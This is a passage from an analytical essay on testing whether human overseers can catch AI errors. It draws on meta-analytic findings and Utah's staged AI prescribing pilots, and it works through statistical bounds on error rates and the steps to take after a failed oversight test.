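If Green is right, requiring oversight can do harm by making a flawed system seem safe enough to use and creating what Gaube and colleagues call an illusion of control. Green therefore wants evidence that people can oversee a system before a policy relies on them to do so. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* applies this idea to European law. It reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice.

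Overseers do sometimes succeed. The same article mentions drivers who intervened when their autonomous cars were getting into danger, and child welfare experts who corrected wrong algorithmic advice. The people who classified birds corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's errors. These cases don't show how often overseers succeed in general.

Green's critics can also reply that the result depends on the design. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. The typical study lasted one session, had about 30 trials and gave participants no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback in any condition.

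| What participants received | Combination compared with the better of the two alone (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Feedback may help people learn when to trust an explanation. But the last row is based on only 24 results, and its interval includes zero. No study in the review varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern.

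Another design gives people fewer decisions. Sterz and colleagues describe software that produces a set of possible answers, with a guaranteed minimum probability that the set contains the right one. The software acts on the answer if there is only one, and a person chooses if there are several. For certain tasks, people who could choose only from the set were more accurate than people who could choose any answer. However, nobody can correct the software when the right answer is missing from the set.

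The reply about design is convincing, but it strengthens the case for Green's remedy, because if the result depends on the design, nobody can know whether a particular oversight system works without testing it. Even with a well-designed interface, people who spot fake reviews only 55 per cent of the time may be unable to oversee an AI that does this task. Blaming every failure on poor design would keep us from recognising tasks that are unsuitable for human oversight.

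Requiring evidence first may deprive people of a useful system during testing. Gaube and colleagues also warn that legal criteria for oversight are difficult to turn into measurements, so a poor test could give false reassurance. As a compromise, an organisation can launch the system in stages and collect evidence while people still check every output.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah began a staged launch of this kind in October 2026. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026, Becker's Hospital Review) describes an AI from Nolla Health that writes initial prescriptions for acne. The AI can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, and it does not treat severe acne.

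According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. In the third stage, a physician reviews a sample every week.

Suppose the reviewers find no errors. If the AI's true error rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives approximately

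p = 3/n

If no errors occur in 100 patients, the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is 3 per cent. If none occur in 500, it is 0.6 per cent. If the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no errors would be less than 5 per cent.

*Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) describes the second stage as covering "the first 500 prescriptions", which suggests that the 500 include the first 100. If the second stage instead adds 500 new patients, the total is 600 and the bound is 0.5 per cent.

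The calculation assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only a share H, the bound rises to 3/(nH), and a physician who approves everything without looking provides no evidence at all. The table shows how the bound changes under different assumptions:

| Assumption | Upper bound after 100 patients | Upper bound after 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| No errors seen, and reviewers catch all errors | 3% | 0.6% |
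| No errors seen, but reviewers catch only half | 6% | 1.2% |
| One error seen, and reviewers catch all errors | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| No errors seen in a group that makes up a tenth of patients, and reviewers catch all errors | 26% | 6% |

The last row matters for an AI that judges photographs of faces. If a tenth of the patients have dark skin, even 500 prescriptions without an error would not rule out an error rate of 6 per cent for those patients.

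The bound also assumes that later patients resemble the early ones and that the AI stays the same. If Nolla Health updates its model after 400 patients, their results are weaker evidence about the new version. The reviewers must also have enough information to recognise an error. If a patient forgets to mention an allergy, the physician and the AI may both approve the same unsuitable cream.

Clinicians are unlikely to agree with every recommendation the AI makes. Nolla Health says that they agreed with more than 96 per cent of its AI's recommendations in real cases. If they disagreed with 4 per cent, there would typically be 20 disagreements in 500 cases, and the chance of having none in 100 cases would be less than 2 per cent. Some disagreements will be matters of taste and others will involve serious errors, so someone has to classify them before the next stage begins.

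Utah's regulators described such a process for an earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board asked the regulators to suspend the pilot. In reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explained that reviewers score each disagreement for risk, and that the pilot can enter its next phase only if the first is consistently safe. The regulators refused to suspend the pilot because a physician still reviewed every renewal, which is a good reason only if the physicians catch the errors.

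In a third pilot, with the company Legion, the Utah Department of Commerce will pass the AI only if physicians agree with it in more than 98 per cent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000. But the AI would also pass if physicians simply approved everything. Regulators could guard against this by adding prescriptions known to be wrong to the cases under review and automatically blocking them before they reach a pharmacy.

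Checking a weekly sample protects patients much less than reviewing every prescription. Suppose the acne AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a week, 0.6 per cent of them are wrong, and a physician checks 50. The sample would contain an error in only about one week in four. On average, more than 20 patients would receive a wrong prescription before the physician saw the first one. This may be acceptable for a mild skin cream, but not for a drug with dangerous side effects.

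The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla Health fully responsible for monitoring. It also bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm, which gives Nolla a financial reason to look for errors.

### When to repeat a test and what to do after a failure

An organisation should repeat its tests whenever something they depend on changes, such as the model, interface, staffing or kind of patients. It should also repeat them after a serious incident and at regular intervals, because overseers can lose skill or attention without any visible change.

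The interval between tests depends on how much harm could build up before the next one. Suppose the radiologists' hit rate fell from 95 to 80 per cent the day after a test. With the figures used earlier to set the hospital's thresholds, this drop would seriously harm about 1.7 more patients before the next test if tests were yearly, or about 0.4 if they were quarterly. The hospital could also seed a few errors every week, which would reveal a large drop sooner than a yearly test.

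After a failed test, organisations should first protect the people whose cases are arriving now. The hospital could reduce the number of scans per radiologist, stop using the software for patients who have had surgery, or suspend the software entirely. Utah could return to an earlier stage and have physicians approve every prescription again. Organisations should agree on these steps before the test, because nobody yet has a reason to explain away the result.

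They then need to find out which step failed, fix it and test again with new errors. Simply repeating the test until someone passes makes it more likely that they pass by chance. Radiologists with a true hit rate of exactly 95 per cent have a 5 per cent chance of catching all 59 seeded errors in one attempt, but about a 40 per cent chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts.

If no redesign passes, the organisation should stop counting the overseer as a safeguard. It can then use the AI only if the AI meets the limit on harm by itself and the law allows it to run without effective oversight. Article 14 of the EU AI Act will prohibit high-risk systems from running without effective oversight once it applies.
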